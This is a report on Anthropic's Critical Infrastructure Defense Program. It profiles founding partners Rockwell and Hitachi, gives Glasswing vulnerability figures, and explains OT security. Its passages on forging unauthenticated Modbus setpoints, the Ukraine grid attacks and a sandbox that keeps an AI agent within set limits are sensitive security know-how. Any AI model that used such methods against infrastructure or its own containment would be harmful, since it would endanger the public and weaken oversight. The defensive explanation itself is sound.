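# The founding partners of Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

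## What the program is and what it is meant to protect

Through the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP), the AI company Anthropic supplies models, engineers and threat research to firms that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Anthropic launched the program on 8 October 2026 with eleven founding partners. Two make industrial equipment (Rockwell Automation and Hitachi), five are security companies (Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and four are consultancies (PwC, Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen). The program is part of a wider effort that Anthropic (2026) named the Cyber Mission, which also includes a free scanner for open-source code.

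The models are the strongest versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, which can read code, search it for flaws and write fixes. The engineers are Anthropic staff who work on site. Threat research is the study of who attacks such systems and how. According to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026), partners will use these resources to find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use) in their customers' systems.

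Under the program, Claude reaches a water utility through the separate companies that supply its controllers, network monitoring and security advice. This seems sensible, since a small utility is unlikely to employ anyone who could apply a frontier model to its pumps, and Anthropic itself pointed to "severe resource shortages" among the defenders. Anthropic also deals directly with some of the organisations at risk. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reported that Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. The uses included scanning and patching code, responding to incidents and red teaming (simulated attacks authorised by the owner).

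### One signal through a water plant

The partners mostly defend operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office.

Take a town's water tank, 8 metres deep, with a pump that fills it. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the weight of the water above it and sends the result down a pair of wires as an electric current. By a convention common across industry, 4 milliamps stands for the bottom of the range and 20 for the top. An empty tank gives 4, a full one gives 20, and a current of 10 milliamps means (10 − 4) ÷ 16 × 8 = 3 metres of water. (The scale starts at 4 so that a cut wire, which gives 0, does not look like an empty tank.)

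The wires end at a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, breakers or motors. It sits in a cabinet near the pump and runs one short program repeatedly, usually many times a second. On each pass it reads its inputs, works through its logic and sets its outputs. In this plant, the PLC switches the pump on when the reading drops below 3 metres, switches it off above 7 metres, and leaves it as it is in between. It starts the pump without involving a person or an office computer, by closing a small electrical contact that energises the motor starter.

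The operator monitors the tank through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and controlling equipment over a wide area. Every few seconds, a SCADA server reads numbered memory locations in the PLC, called registers, and displays their contents on a screen as a water level and a pump symbol. The operator can also use SCADA to change settings. For example, an operator who wants a fuller tank before a hot weekend might enter a switch-off level of 7.5 metres. The server then sends the PLC a message that overwrites the old number, and from its next pass onward the PLC compares the water level with 7.5 metres. The sensor, the PLC, the server and the network connecting them make up an industrial control system (ICS).

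Suppose an attacker who can send messages on that network writes 9 metres into the same register. The tank is only 8 metres deep, so the reading never reaches 9 and the pump never stops. Water runs over the top until somebody notices or a separate float switch cuts the power. Every device has worked as designed. An overflowing tank is a nuisance, but a similar change to the settings of the pump that doses chlorine could make people ill.

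### Why such systems are hard to defend

The false command works because many industrial protocols have no authentication, meaning no check on who sent a message. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that a great deal of equipment still uses, is the standard example. A basic Modbus message contains a device's address, a code for the action (such as reading or writing a register) and the data. It has no field for a password or a signature. The PLC cannot distinguish the operator's server from a laptop plugged into a spare socket, and it acts on a message from either unless something else blocks it. Engineers at the time assumed that anyone connected to the network was already inside the plant, which was mostly true until companies began to connect plant networks to office networks and the internet.

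Secure versions of Modbus and other industrial protocols exist, but both ends of a link have to support them, and a controller from 2003 generally does not.

This kind of weakness is awkward for a model that hunts for bugs, because there may be no bug to find. Even if Claude scanned the PLC's firmware perfectly and the vendor fixed every mistake it found, the false 9 metres would still go through. The utility has to address the weakness another way, such as with a firewall rule that lets only the SCADA server send write commands. Security engineers call this a compensating control, meaning a measure that reduces the risk of an unpatched flaw.

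Plants also have ordinary bugs. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explained that plants run the same controllers, control software and networks for decades, and that operators often cannot take them offline to install a patch, so known flaws may stay open for years. Updating a PLC's firmware may mean stopping the PLC, which means stopping the pump it controls or having someone run it by hand. Afterwards, an engineer has to check that the logic still behaves as before. Many operators wait for a planned shutdown. If the equipment is old enough, the manufacturer may no longer issue patches.

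The partners that specialise in this field made much the same point before the program existed. Dragos wrote that flaws in operational technology (OT) software carry a different risk because the software stays in service much longer, and that most AI-assisted bug-finding had been developed and tested on IT systems. A strong record of finding bugs in browsers and operating systems is therefore only indirect evidence of how well AI would find them in a pumping station's software. CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* listed old technology, operating limits and safety requirements as reasons a patch alone may not be enough.

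Anthropic concedes much of this. "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix," it wrote in a passage of the launch announcement that Johnson quoted. It claimed more narrowly that the models can help find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them to cut off power or make water unsafe. Anthropic wrote that state-sponsored attackers have spent years gaining footholds in infrastructure systems so that they can disrupt them. AI adds to this threat by making attacks quicker and cheaper to carry out.

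### From Project Glasswing to the new program

The program grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to give vetted organisations its strongest models for finding software flaws. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release because attackers could also use it to find flaws, and Anthropic judged that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to separate defensive use from attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners, said that over 40 more organisations had access, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The named partners were technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, and none of them had industrial control as its main business.

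The project went very well by its own standards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that after about a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

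Anthropic gave few details of the partners' findings, on the ground that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. It was more open about a parallel effort of its own, in which it ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and those numbers show where the work got stuck:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity that the model reported | 23,019 |
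| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that human reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Of the checked candidates, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of the checked candidates, real and in fact high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Of the reported flaws, patched | 75 |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, and somewhat less often about how severe it was. The main obstacle was a shortage of people to reproduce each flaw, write it up and design a repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said the figure of 75 was low partly because many reports were still within the usual 90-day period before disclosure and some maintainers patch without announcing it, but it also called the figure a sign of a genuine problem.

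The problem remained in October, when the total had passed 29,000 candidates and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The harshest assessment came a month later, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 217 marked as fixed. It found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

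That ratio, about 0.6%, is probably too harsh a measure. Most of the 37,966 seem to be candidates that no human had yet reviewed, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and accepted only part of it, noting that the ledger covers only open-source code and so omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco repairs quietly in its own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's count as 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight. It is unclear why this count is so far above VulnCheck's 217, though the later date and a different definition of "fixed" may each explain some of the gap.

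When Anthropic announced the CIDP, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "but we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This explains why the program includes engineers. A firm that already has more findings than it can handle gains little from a model that produces more, but it may benefit from people who help it check and rank those findings and fix the vulnerabilities.

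Anthropic also started the new program because industrial companies had felt left out of the old one. In May, OT suppliers and their trade groups were pressing for access to Mythos Preview and voicing frustration in roundtables about the choice of technology and finance firms, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). Their complaint was reasonable, since attackers often target the systems they supply. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and some other industries had not been well represented in the first group. It also announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixed software into use.

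Hitachi, Dragos and Nozomi Networks, all future founding partners, joined in that second wave. Hitachi (2026) announced on 8 June that it would use Mythos Preview on the software it builds for energy and other infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had taken part from the start, so at least five of the eleven founding partners had worked with Anthropic's restricted models before October.

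The task has changed since Glasswing, in which companies mostly searched code that they wrote or maintained themselves and could repair. In the CIDP, they are to work on their customers' systems, where another manufacturer may have made the faulty device and the utility decides whether to stop a pump.

In late August, before the program launched, a letter from OpenAI and Anthropic urged security and technology companies to make "AI-powered defense accessible and deployable for critical infrastructure operators", a call summarised in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 6 October, two days before the launch, Anthropic reorganised access to its models for security work, most of which the versions of Claude on general sale block as a precaution. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers under which qualifying security professionals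 can use the most capable models with fewer blocks. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* described the change as a merger of the Cyber Verification Program with Glasswing.

A security firm could therefore apply for the models without joining the CIDP. The new program mainly adds on-site help and research, plus whatever the partners learn from one another. It is unclear whether that is enough. Anthropic had not solved the problem of slow patching in open-source software, where a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and the program now faces the same problem in a field where a patch may be delayed for years. Sabin noted at the launch that nobody had explained how partners would test fixes without disrupting a utility, or who would pay for the computing.

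### The eleven founding partners

Anthropic described the partners as consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. Some of the security companies specialise in industrial plants and others mostly protect office computers, so the two groups see different parts of an attack.

| Group | Founding partners | Ordinary business, in terms of the water plant |
|---|---|---|
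| Equipment makers | Rockwell Automation, Hitachi | Rockwell makes PLCs and the software for programming them; Hitachi builds comparable control equipment for power grids and railways |
| Industrial security specialists | Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber | They examine traffic and other data from the plant for unknown devices and signs of intrusion, such as an unexpected write to a register |
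| General security vendors | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | They protect the utility's office computers and the boundary between the office network and the plant |
| Consultancies | Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte, PwC | They assess the utility's security, advise on it, and often install or run the defences |

The groups overlap somewhat, since Hitachi also sells IT services and Dragos investigates break-ins much as a consultancy would, but they still differ in what they can do. If Claude finds a flaw in a PLC's firmware, only the manufacturer can issue a proper patch. A monitoring firm can watch for attempts to use the flaw, a firewall vendor can block some of them, and a consultancy can help the utility decide what to do first. Only two of the eleven make control equipment as a main business, and large manufacturers such as Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB are not founding partners.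 If the flaw is in one of their controllers, a founding partner can offer the utility a compensating control until the manufacturer issues a patch.

It is much less clear which partner will do which part of this work. Anthropic spoke of the partners as a group, and none of the reports by Sabin, Johnson and Constantin mentions a separate task for any of them. Hitachi has given a little more detail about its own role. Constantin reported that it will join the program's working groups and share its knowledge of operational technology. Anthropic also said that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and to help customers do the same, but the reports do not identify them. A firm's inclusion on the list therefore shows that it has agreed to take part, but very little about what it has done with Claude so far.

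Anthropic called the founding group a "small cohort of providers" from which it wants to learn which strategies work, which leaves room for more members. It does not appear to have added any. On 11 November, the newest entries in Anthropic's *Partnerships* index included a late-October agreement with the US government's purchasing agency but nothing about new CIDP members. This is weak evidence, because those entries did not include the program's launch either.

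## Rockwell Automation: the maker of the controllers

Rockwell Automation makes the Logix family of PLCs, which it sells under the Allen-Bradley brand. ControlLogix is the larger, modular type, while a CompactLogix might run a single machine or a pumping station. Both come in GuardLogix versions that also handle safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its gate. The company is based in Milwaukee and employs about 27,000 people.

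If Rockwell had equipped the town's water tank, an engineer would have written the rule about 3 and 7 metres in Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Rockwell's programming software, and downloaded it from a laptop to the controller. The operator's screen might run on FactoryTalk View, part of Rockwell's wide FactoryTalk range of plant software, which also includes a historian that stores past readings. Another Rockwell program, RSLinx Classic, carries messages between this software and the controllers, according to *Multiple Denial-of-Service Vulnerabilities in Rockwell Automation RSLinx Classic*, a brief from 1898 & Co., a consultancy that advises industrial operators.

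Researchers at a monitoring company or a consultancy can buy a Rockwell controller and analyze its firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, but they have to work from machine code, without the names and comments that programmers put in source code. Rockwell has the source code, the hardware designs and some of the people who created them. Only Rockwell can issue the official patch, and recent Logix controllers check for its digital signature before they accept new firmware, so a utility could not install its own fix even if Claude wrote a correct one.

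Rockwell can also decide not to issue a patch. In September 2026 it disclosed a flaw in every version of the 1756-ENBT, a module that connects a rack of ControlLogix equipment to an Ethernet network. Antipov (2026), in *Регуляторы удивлены. В Rockwell нашли атаку на свои системы*, reported that Rockwell will not correct the firmware because it has discontinued the module, and that it advises customers to move to a newer one. With a better bug-finding model, owners of old modules might only learn of flaws sooner, without getting a patch.

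### From discovery to advisory

Rockwell can learn of a flaw from a customer, an independent researcher, its own testers or a government laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Rockwell Automation Signs on to the Department of Energy’s Cyber Testing* (2024) announced that Rockwell would supply components for a federal program that looks for vulnerabilities in energy equipment. Under Rockwell's vulnerability policy, the company's product security team acknowledges an outside report within 24 business hours and works with the sender to identify the problem.

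Rockwell found the flaw in this example during its own routine testing. It affects recent Logix controllers and is listed as CVE-2026-9637 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Rockwell Automation's *CompactLogix® 5380 / ControlLogix® 5580* (2026), an advisory of 1 September, explains that a mistake in how the firmware handles memory can make a controller stop completely. Someone then has to switch its power off and on again, which at an unstaffed pumping station means sending a person to the site.

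Next, a tester from outside the development team checks the flaw independently, and the product's engineers and security specialists try to reproduce it. Rockwell treats the flaw as valid only once they succeed. The same kind of checking overwhelmed reviewers in Project Glasswing, and it is probably slower for controllers, since some faults may appear only on the physical device.

Rockwell then scores the flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that combines how easily an attacker could use a flaw with how much harm would follow. The Logix flaw scores 7.5 under version 3.1, Rockwell's standard, and 8.7 under the newer version 4.0. Version 3.1 counts harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a flaw that only stops the affected device cannot score above 7.5.

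That ceiling suits office systems better than industrial plants. 1898 & Co. pointed out in *Denial-of-Service Vulnerability in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers* that IT departments often treat denial-of-service flaws as secondary, but in OT the first priority is to keep the equipment running. Rockwell tells customers to use the score as a baseline and to consider where the device sits.

The product team also has to write the repair, often several times over. Plants tend to stay on the firmware version with which they tested their control program, so Rockwell maintains several versions at once. The corrections for the Logix flaw were the same across four controller families (ControlLogix 5580, CompactLogix 5380 and their two GuardLogix counterparts):

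| Firmware version in use | Affected releases | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| 33 and earlier | All | None in the same version; 1898 & Co. advises moving to 37.011 |
| 34 | 34.011 to 34.014 | 34.015 |
| 35 | 35.011 to 35.013 | 35.014 |
| 36 | 36.011 to 36.012 | 36.013 |

A plant on version 35 can therefore install a small update, while a plant on version 32 has to move up several versions and convert its control program to match. Rockwell offered only its general security advice to customers who could do neither.

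Before releasing firmware, a manufacturer normally runs regression tests, which repeat older tests to check that the repair has not broken something else. A repaired controller must still read its inputs and set its outputs on time, communicate with many other modules and, if it is a GuardLogix, carry out its safety functions. With four controller families and at least three repaired versions, Rockwell may have had a dozen or more combinations to test. Its vulnerability policy does not cover this stage, and Rockwell Automation's *Trust Center* mentions only a certified process for secure software development. It is therefore unclear how long the tests take or how far Rockwell has automated them.

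According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9637* (2026), Rockwell, which can assign catalogue numbers for its own products, reserved this one on 26 May and published the entry on 1 September, 98 days later. This is only a rough measure of the repair time, because a company may reserve a number well before or after it understands a flaw. Still, it is far longer than the two-week average for serious bugs in Glasswing's open-source work.

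The last step is disclosure, which Rockwell coordinates with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) issued its own advisory on the Logix flaw on 1 September, one of eight it released that day. Seven of the eight were about Rockwell products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Rockwell Automation security advisory (AV26-869)* (2026) the same day. Two days later, WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, sent the list to water utilities in its digest, *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026). The timing matters because attackers read advisories too, and a utility that hears late has less time to plan the shutdown it may need to install the firmware.

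Rockwell published seven advisories in one day, and Kovacs (2026), in *Rockwell Automation Patches Over a Dozen Vulnerabilities Across Products*, counted more than a dozen flaws in them. The number of advisories is a poor measure of how unsafe a company's products are, because a manufacturer that tests its own products and reports what it finds will publish more advisories than one that does not look.

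Rockwell mistakenly contradicted itself in the Logix advisory. It marked the flaw at the top as a known exploited vulnerability, meaning that attackers had already used it, but said the opposite in the details further down. Antipov noticed this and concluded that nobody should yet treat the flaw as one used in real attacks. 1898 & Co. likewise found that CISA knew of no public exploitation. The mistake matters because an operator might bring forward a plant shutdown on seeing the label.

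### Rockwell in Project Glasswing and the CIDP

Attackers were already interested in Rockwell's equipment when Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members. In May, Nextgov reported that hackers backed by Iran had disrupted control systems in several US infrastructure sectors and had targeted devices made by Rockwell. On 20 March, Rockwell Automation (2026) published security guidance that still listed, among other flaws, a 2021 authentication bypass in Logix controllers.

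When Anthropic extended Glasswing in June, it wrote that later expansions would give priority to more providers of essential infrastructure. Rockwell was a late addition, announcing on 15 September that it had joined, about three weeks before the CIDP began. At least six of the CIDP's founding partners, including Rockwell, had access to Anthropic's restricted models before the program started.

According to Baystreet.ca's *Rockwell Joins Project Glasswing*, Rockwell's security teams have controlled access to Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, and are "exploring ways to accelerate" the discovery, validation, prioritisation and remediation of flaws. These steps match Rockwell's own process quite closely, from the first report to the repair, except that they leave out disclosure. The word "exploring" is cautious, and the advisories of 1 September came too early to have resulted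 from the membership.

Claude could plausibly help most at the start of the process, because it can read source code directly and Rockwell has a great deal of it, some presumably old. Rockwell may then have many possible flaws to review, as did Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery. SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026) reported that Rubrik received so many from Mythos Preview that it redesigned its review process instead of adding reviewers. A dedicated team built software around the model to supply business and security context. The first scans covered whole code repositories, and later ones focused on patterns found in the first. Rubrik reported that this greatly reduced the raw findings to a list of priorities, but gave no numbers. It decided against automating every repair.

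Rockwell would face all of Rubrik's difficulties, plus those of updating hardware. If Claude doubled the number of flaws confirmed in Logix firmware, Rockwell would still have to test each fix on real controllers, and each customer would still need a suitable plant shutdown to install it. Rockwell might have to combine more fixes into each release, which would spare customers some shutdowns but leave the flaws found first unpatched for longer.

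Rockwell does not appear to have published anything about its part in the CIDP or any results from using Claude. It could help most by giving other partners a quick route to an official patch when they find a flaw in a Logix controller at a customer's plant. Rockwell has already partnered with Dragos, another founding partner, on incident response and threat intelligence, and invested in the company in 2021.

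### SecureOT

Rockwell also sells security directly to operators. On 12 November 2025, it launched SecureOT, which combines software and services for manufacturers and critical infrastructure (Rockwell Automation, 2025). It already owned Verve Industrial, whose software it described as a vendor-neutral platform for listing a plant's devices and managing and fixing their vulnerabilities. SecureOT seems to do many of the same things.

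The Logix advisory is nearly useless without a list of the plant's devices. An operator with 200 controllers has to know which run release 35.012 and which run 35.014, and in many plants the only record is an old spreadsheet. "Vendor-neutral" is important too, because a plant that has bought equipment over 30 years rarely has a single supplier.

In June 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) added three offerings: a set of security assessments, a managed service in which Rockwell's staff help run the SecureOT software for the customer, and Managed Secure Remote Access, which covers how engineers connect to a plant from elsewhere. Remote connections are convenient for maintenance but are also an obvious way in for an attacker.

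Rockwell Automation (2026) announced in July that Luminus, a Belgian energy company, had selected its SecureOT platform. The selection shows that Rockwell's security business extends beyond factories to the kind of company the CIDP is meant to protect, though it is little evidence of how well the software works in use. In a smaller service project, Rockwell is providing a security assessment for Indinvest LT, an aluminium producer, through H.S. Automation, a specialist in aluminium profile plants. Indinvest expects the assessment to establish a baseline and identify areas for improvement.

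None of this depends on Claude. SecureOT is Rockwell's ordinary business, and the company has not announced that Anthropic's models are part of it.

### An AI agent that works offline

On 3 December 2026, two months after the CIDP began, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration with the chipmaker NVIDIA in which an AI agent writes PLC code without any external connection. The agent uses a version of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, that Rockwell trained further for industrial work. The model runs alongside Studio 5000 on a computer at the plant, such as one of Rockwell's industrial PCs with a graphics processor, so neither the plant's data nor its code goes to an outside cloud.

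FactoryTalk Conductor, Rockwell's software for managing industrial AI, deploys the agent. A separate program, OpenShell, runs the agent in an isolated environment and controls which files, networks, passwords and systems it can reach. OpenShell blocks all access by default and allows only what an approved task requires. It can block and record attempts to reach anything else. Because OpenShell enforces these limits from outside the agent, it is harder for the agent to bypass them with arguments or code.

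This design is sensible but addresses only part of the risk. OpenShell could stop the agent from opening a forbidden file, but it would not catch a program that switches the pump off at 9 metres in a tank 8 metres deep. An engineer still has to read and test the code. Rockwell's announcement contains no figures on how often the agent writes correct code.

Rockwell said it chose the offline design because manufacturers are cautious about letting AI interact with control systems, for reasons of cybersecurity, safety and intellectual property. A factory's control program may contain its production method. The water plant's program has no trade secrets, but it shows which register holds the switch-off level, which the attacker with the false 9 metres needed to know. An operator may also worry that any new link from the plant network to the internet is one more thing to defend.

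It is unclear how widespread the reluctance is. Rockwell has a product to sell here, and it gave no survey or customer figures. It also sells to companies with fewer objections. In April, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced joint demonstrations with Amazon Web Services of cloud-connected factory design and operations. Operators that buy Rockwell's managed services already let outsiders see much of their plant. Many of them probably object less to the cloud itself than to sending particular data to a company they have no suitable contract with.

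This matters for the CIDP because Claude runs in data centres operated by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and customers cannot download it to run on site. Anthropic's engineers can visit a site, but any data they ask Claude to examine has to leave it.

This is a fairly small obstacle for Rockwell's work in Glasswing. Rockwell owns the firmware's source code and can decide whether to show it to Claude, so no customer has to hand over anything. If Claude finds a flaw there, Rockwell could release a patch for every plant with the same controller, including plants that would never send a file to a cloud service.

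A partner working on a customer's own system might have to give Claude sensitive files. To judge whether an attacker could reach the chlorine pump, Claude might need the control program, the firewall rules and a map of the network. An operator could remove names and addresses first, but that might also remove the detail needed to find the problem. It could instead use a local model for the sensitive files and Claude for general questions, but then the most revealing material would go to what is probably the weaker model. Anthropic does not appear to have explained how the CIDP will handle such data.

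A hosted model can also become unavailable at short notice. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners on 12 June 2026, and that it was working with the US government to restore it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that by 16 June more than 30 people from industry and universities had signed a letter urging the administration to allow access again, partly because network vulnerabilities needed patching. Access had been restored by the time Rockwell joined in September. A few weeks without Claude would delay a manufacturer searching its own code, but could do much more harm to a utility relying on it during a break-in. A model on the plant's own computer, even a weaker one, would still be running.

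## Hitachi: power grids and railways

Hitachi is much bigger and more diversified than Rockwell, with about 290,000 employees and revenue of roughly 10.6 trillion yen in the year to March 2026. Its subsidiary Hitachi Energy, which it bought from the Swiss-Swedish group ABB in stages between 2020 and 2022, makes transformers, high-voltage switches and the electronics that control them. Hitachi Rail builds trains and signalling systems, and grew considerably in 2024 when it bought the French company Thales's signalling business.

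Hitachi also sells digital services, under the name Lumada, that combine data from customers' equipment with its engineering knowledge, for example to predict when a transformer or a train door is likely to fail. The newest services belong to HMAX, a suite of AI products for infrastructure, which started on the railways. A grid operator can therefore buy a relay from Hitachi, the control-room software that monitors it and a service contract for both. More operators may soon be able to do this, since Hitachi (2025) has committed $1 billion to the United States, mostly for factories that make grid equipment.

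### From the relay to the control centre

A substation is a site where power lines meet and the voltage changes. Each line passes through a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt a short circuit. A small computer called a protective relay measures the current and voltage on the line and signals the breaker when to open.

Suppose a line normally carries 600 amperes, and engineers have set its relay to trip at 1,500. A current transformer scales the current down by 1,000 to 1, so the relay usually reads 0.6 amperes. Then a tree falls on the line and the current jumps to 8,000 amperes. The relay reads 8, above its threshold of 1.5, and sends a trip signal to the breaker, which usually opens within about a tenth of a second. No operator could react that fast, so the relay works without one, and it keeps protecting the line even if the substation loses outside communication.

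A threshold that is too low or too high can do harm. At 500 amperes, the relay would disconnect a healthy line and push its load onto neighbouring lines, which might then overload. At 15,000 amperes, it would not respond to the fallen tree, and equipment could burn until a relay further up the line cut the power.

Hitachi Energy's relays belong to the Relion family. In 2021 the company, then called Hitachi ABB Power Grids, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2021-27196) in several Relion relays and other Hitachi devices. An attacker on the substation network could use it to force a device to restart, disabling it for about 60 seconds. While a relay restarted, the line it protects would have only its backup protection, and the attacker could presumably force another restart.

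Controllers work alongside the relays and handle routine switching. They also enforce interlocks, such as a rule that blocks an operator from opening an isolator (a switch that cannot safely interrupt a current) while it is carrying current. A flaw in a controller could remove that safeguard.

The substation gateway connects all these devices to the control centre. It collects their measurements, translates them into a protocol suited to long distances and passes commands back down. Hitachi's RTU500 series does this job. If an attacker crashed the gateway, the control centre could no longer monitor the substation, but the relays would still protect the lines. It would be much worse if the attacker could send commands through the gateway, because the gateway can reach every remotely operated breaker on the site. Like Modbus, the common long-distance protocols originally had no authentication.

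The control centre has to make sure that power stations across the network produce electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Software measures the difference every few seconds and adjusts the output of power stations. It also estimates the flow on each line and calculates whether the grid could survive losing any one of them. Hitachi Energy sells this software under the name Network Manager. It also sells a smaller product, MicroSCADA, that many utilities use to run individual substations.

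A flaw in a control centre can cause a blackout without sending any command to a breaker. In August 2003, a programming error silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not notice that they were losing lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, though no attacker was involved.

### The attacks in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Months earlier, they had entered the companies' office networks through infected email attachments, then stolen passwords that let them log in to the control systems. That afternoon they opened breakers at dozens of substations using the operators' own software, and some operators watched the cursor move across their screens. The attackers then overwrote the firmware of communication devices in the substations, so the control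 centres could not close the breakers remotely. They also wiped many of the companies' computers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

The breakers had received valid commands, much like the PLC in the water plant that accepted a level of 9 metres. Patches might have made some steps harder, but the attackers mainly needed passwords and a connection from the office to the grid.

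In October 2022 the same group, a Russian military unit known as Sandworm, attacked another Ukrainian power company, this time through Hitachi's software. According to Mandiant, a security company that investigated, the attackers reached a MicroSCADA system and ran a program that comes with it, probably to open breakers. The utility was using a version of MicroSCADA that was no longer supported. Finding every flaw in Hitachi's current source code would have done little for this utility, but a service engineer might have helped a lot by noticing the old version and replacing it.

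### Railway signalling

A railway can usually be made safe by stopping the trains, which is an advantage over a power grid. A signaller who wants to bring a train into a station requests a route. A computer called an interlocking checks that the points (the movable rails) are locked in the right position and that no other train is in the way, and only then clears the signal. On lines with the European Train Control System, a radio centre also sends the train a "movement authority", which sets how far it may go. The onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver is about to exceed that limit. If the radio link fails for long enough, the train stops.

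Many interlockings run the same calculation on three computers and accept a result only if at least two agree. This works well against a broken chip, but a shared programming mistake could make all three produce the same wrong answer. Manufacturers reduce that risk with very strict development methods, and some use different software on each computer.

An attacker is therefore more likely to cause a standstill than a collision. In August 2023, saboteurs in north-western Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting a radio stop signal. The signal had no authentication, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw. When signalling software does have a flaw, the strict methods that make it safe also slow down the repair, because changed safety software generally needs a new assessment before trains can run on it. Even if Claude wrote a correct fix in an hour, the assessment might take just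 as long.

### Hitachi's agreements with Anthropic

Hitachi was an Anthropic customer before it became a partner. According to Avasant's *Hitachi Partners with Anthropic to Build a Foundation for Physical AI*, its subsidiary Hitachi Systems has used Claude to analyse healthcare data since fiscal 2024 and signed an agreement in April 2026 to resell Anthropic's models.

The wider strategic partnership began in May. Hitachi (2026) announced it on 19 May in Tokyo, when it was still 18 May in California. Constantin also dated it to May, but a Thai news report, RYT9's *Hitachi จับมือ Anthropic ยกระดับความปลอดภัยทางไซเบอร์ รับมือความเสี่ยงจาก AI*, gave June. The June date probably comes from confusion with Hitachi's joining of Project Glasswing, which it first announced on 5 June.

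Most of the May agreement is not about security. Hitachi plans to use AI, including Claude, in all its business processes and to train about 100,000 employees in AI. It is also setting up a Frontier AI Deployment Center, beginning with a joint team of about 100 experts that it expects to grow to 300. Jiji Press' *Hitachi, Anthropic to Cooperate on AI System Development* reported that the two companies would develop systems for electricity transmission and railways. Hitachi also intends to build Claude into HMAX, partly so that maintenance staff can ask about equipment in ordinary language. For security, Hitachi's Cyber Center of Excellence is to work with Anthropic on detecting and responding to attacks.

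The same Cyber Center received access to Claude Mythos Preview in June. Hitachi was believed to be the first Japanese manufacturer to disclose such access, according to Jiji Press' *Hitachi to Use Mythos for Infrastructure Software, Products* (2026).

On 9 October, Hitachi (2026) announced that it had joined the CIDP as a founding partner. It said it would take part in the program's working groups and share its expertise in operational technology, as Constantin reported. RYT9 described the aim as strengthening cyber defence by building Claude into products and services in the sectors concerned. RYT9 did not specify whose products, but Hitachi's plans for HMAX suggest that they include its own.

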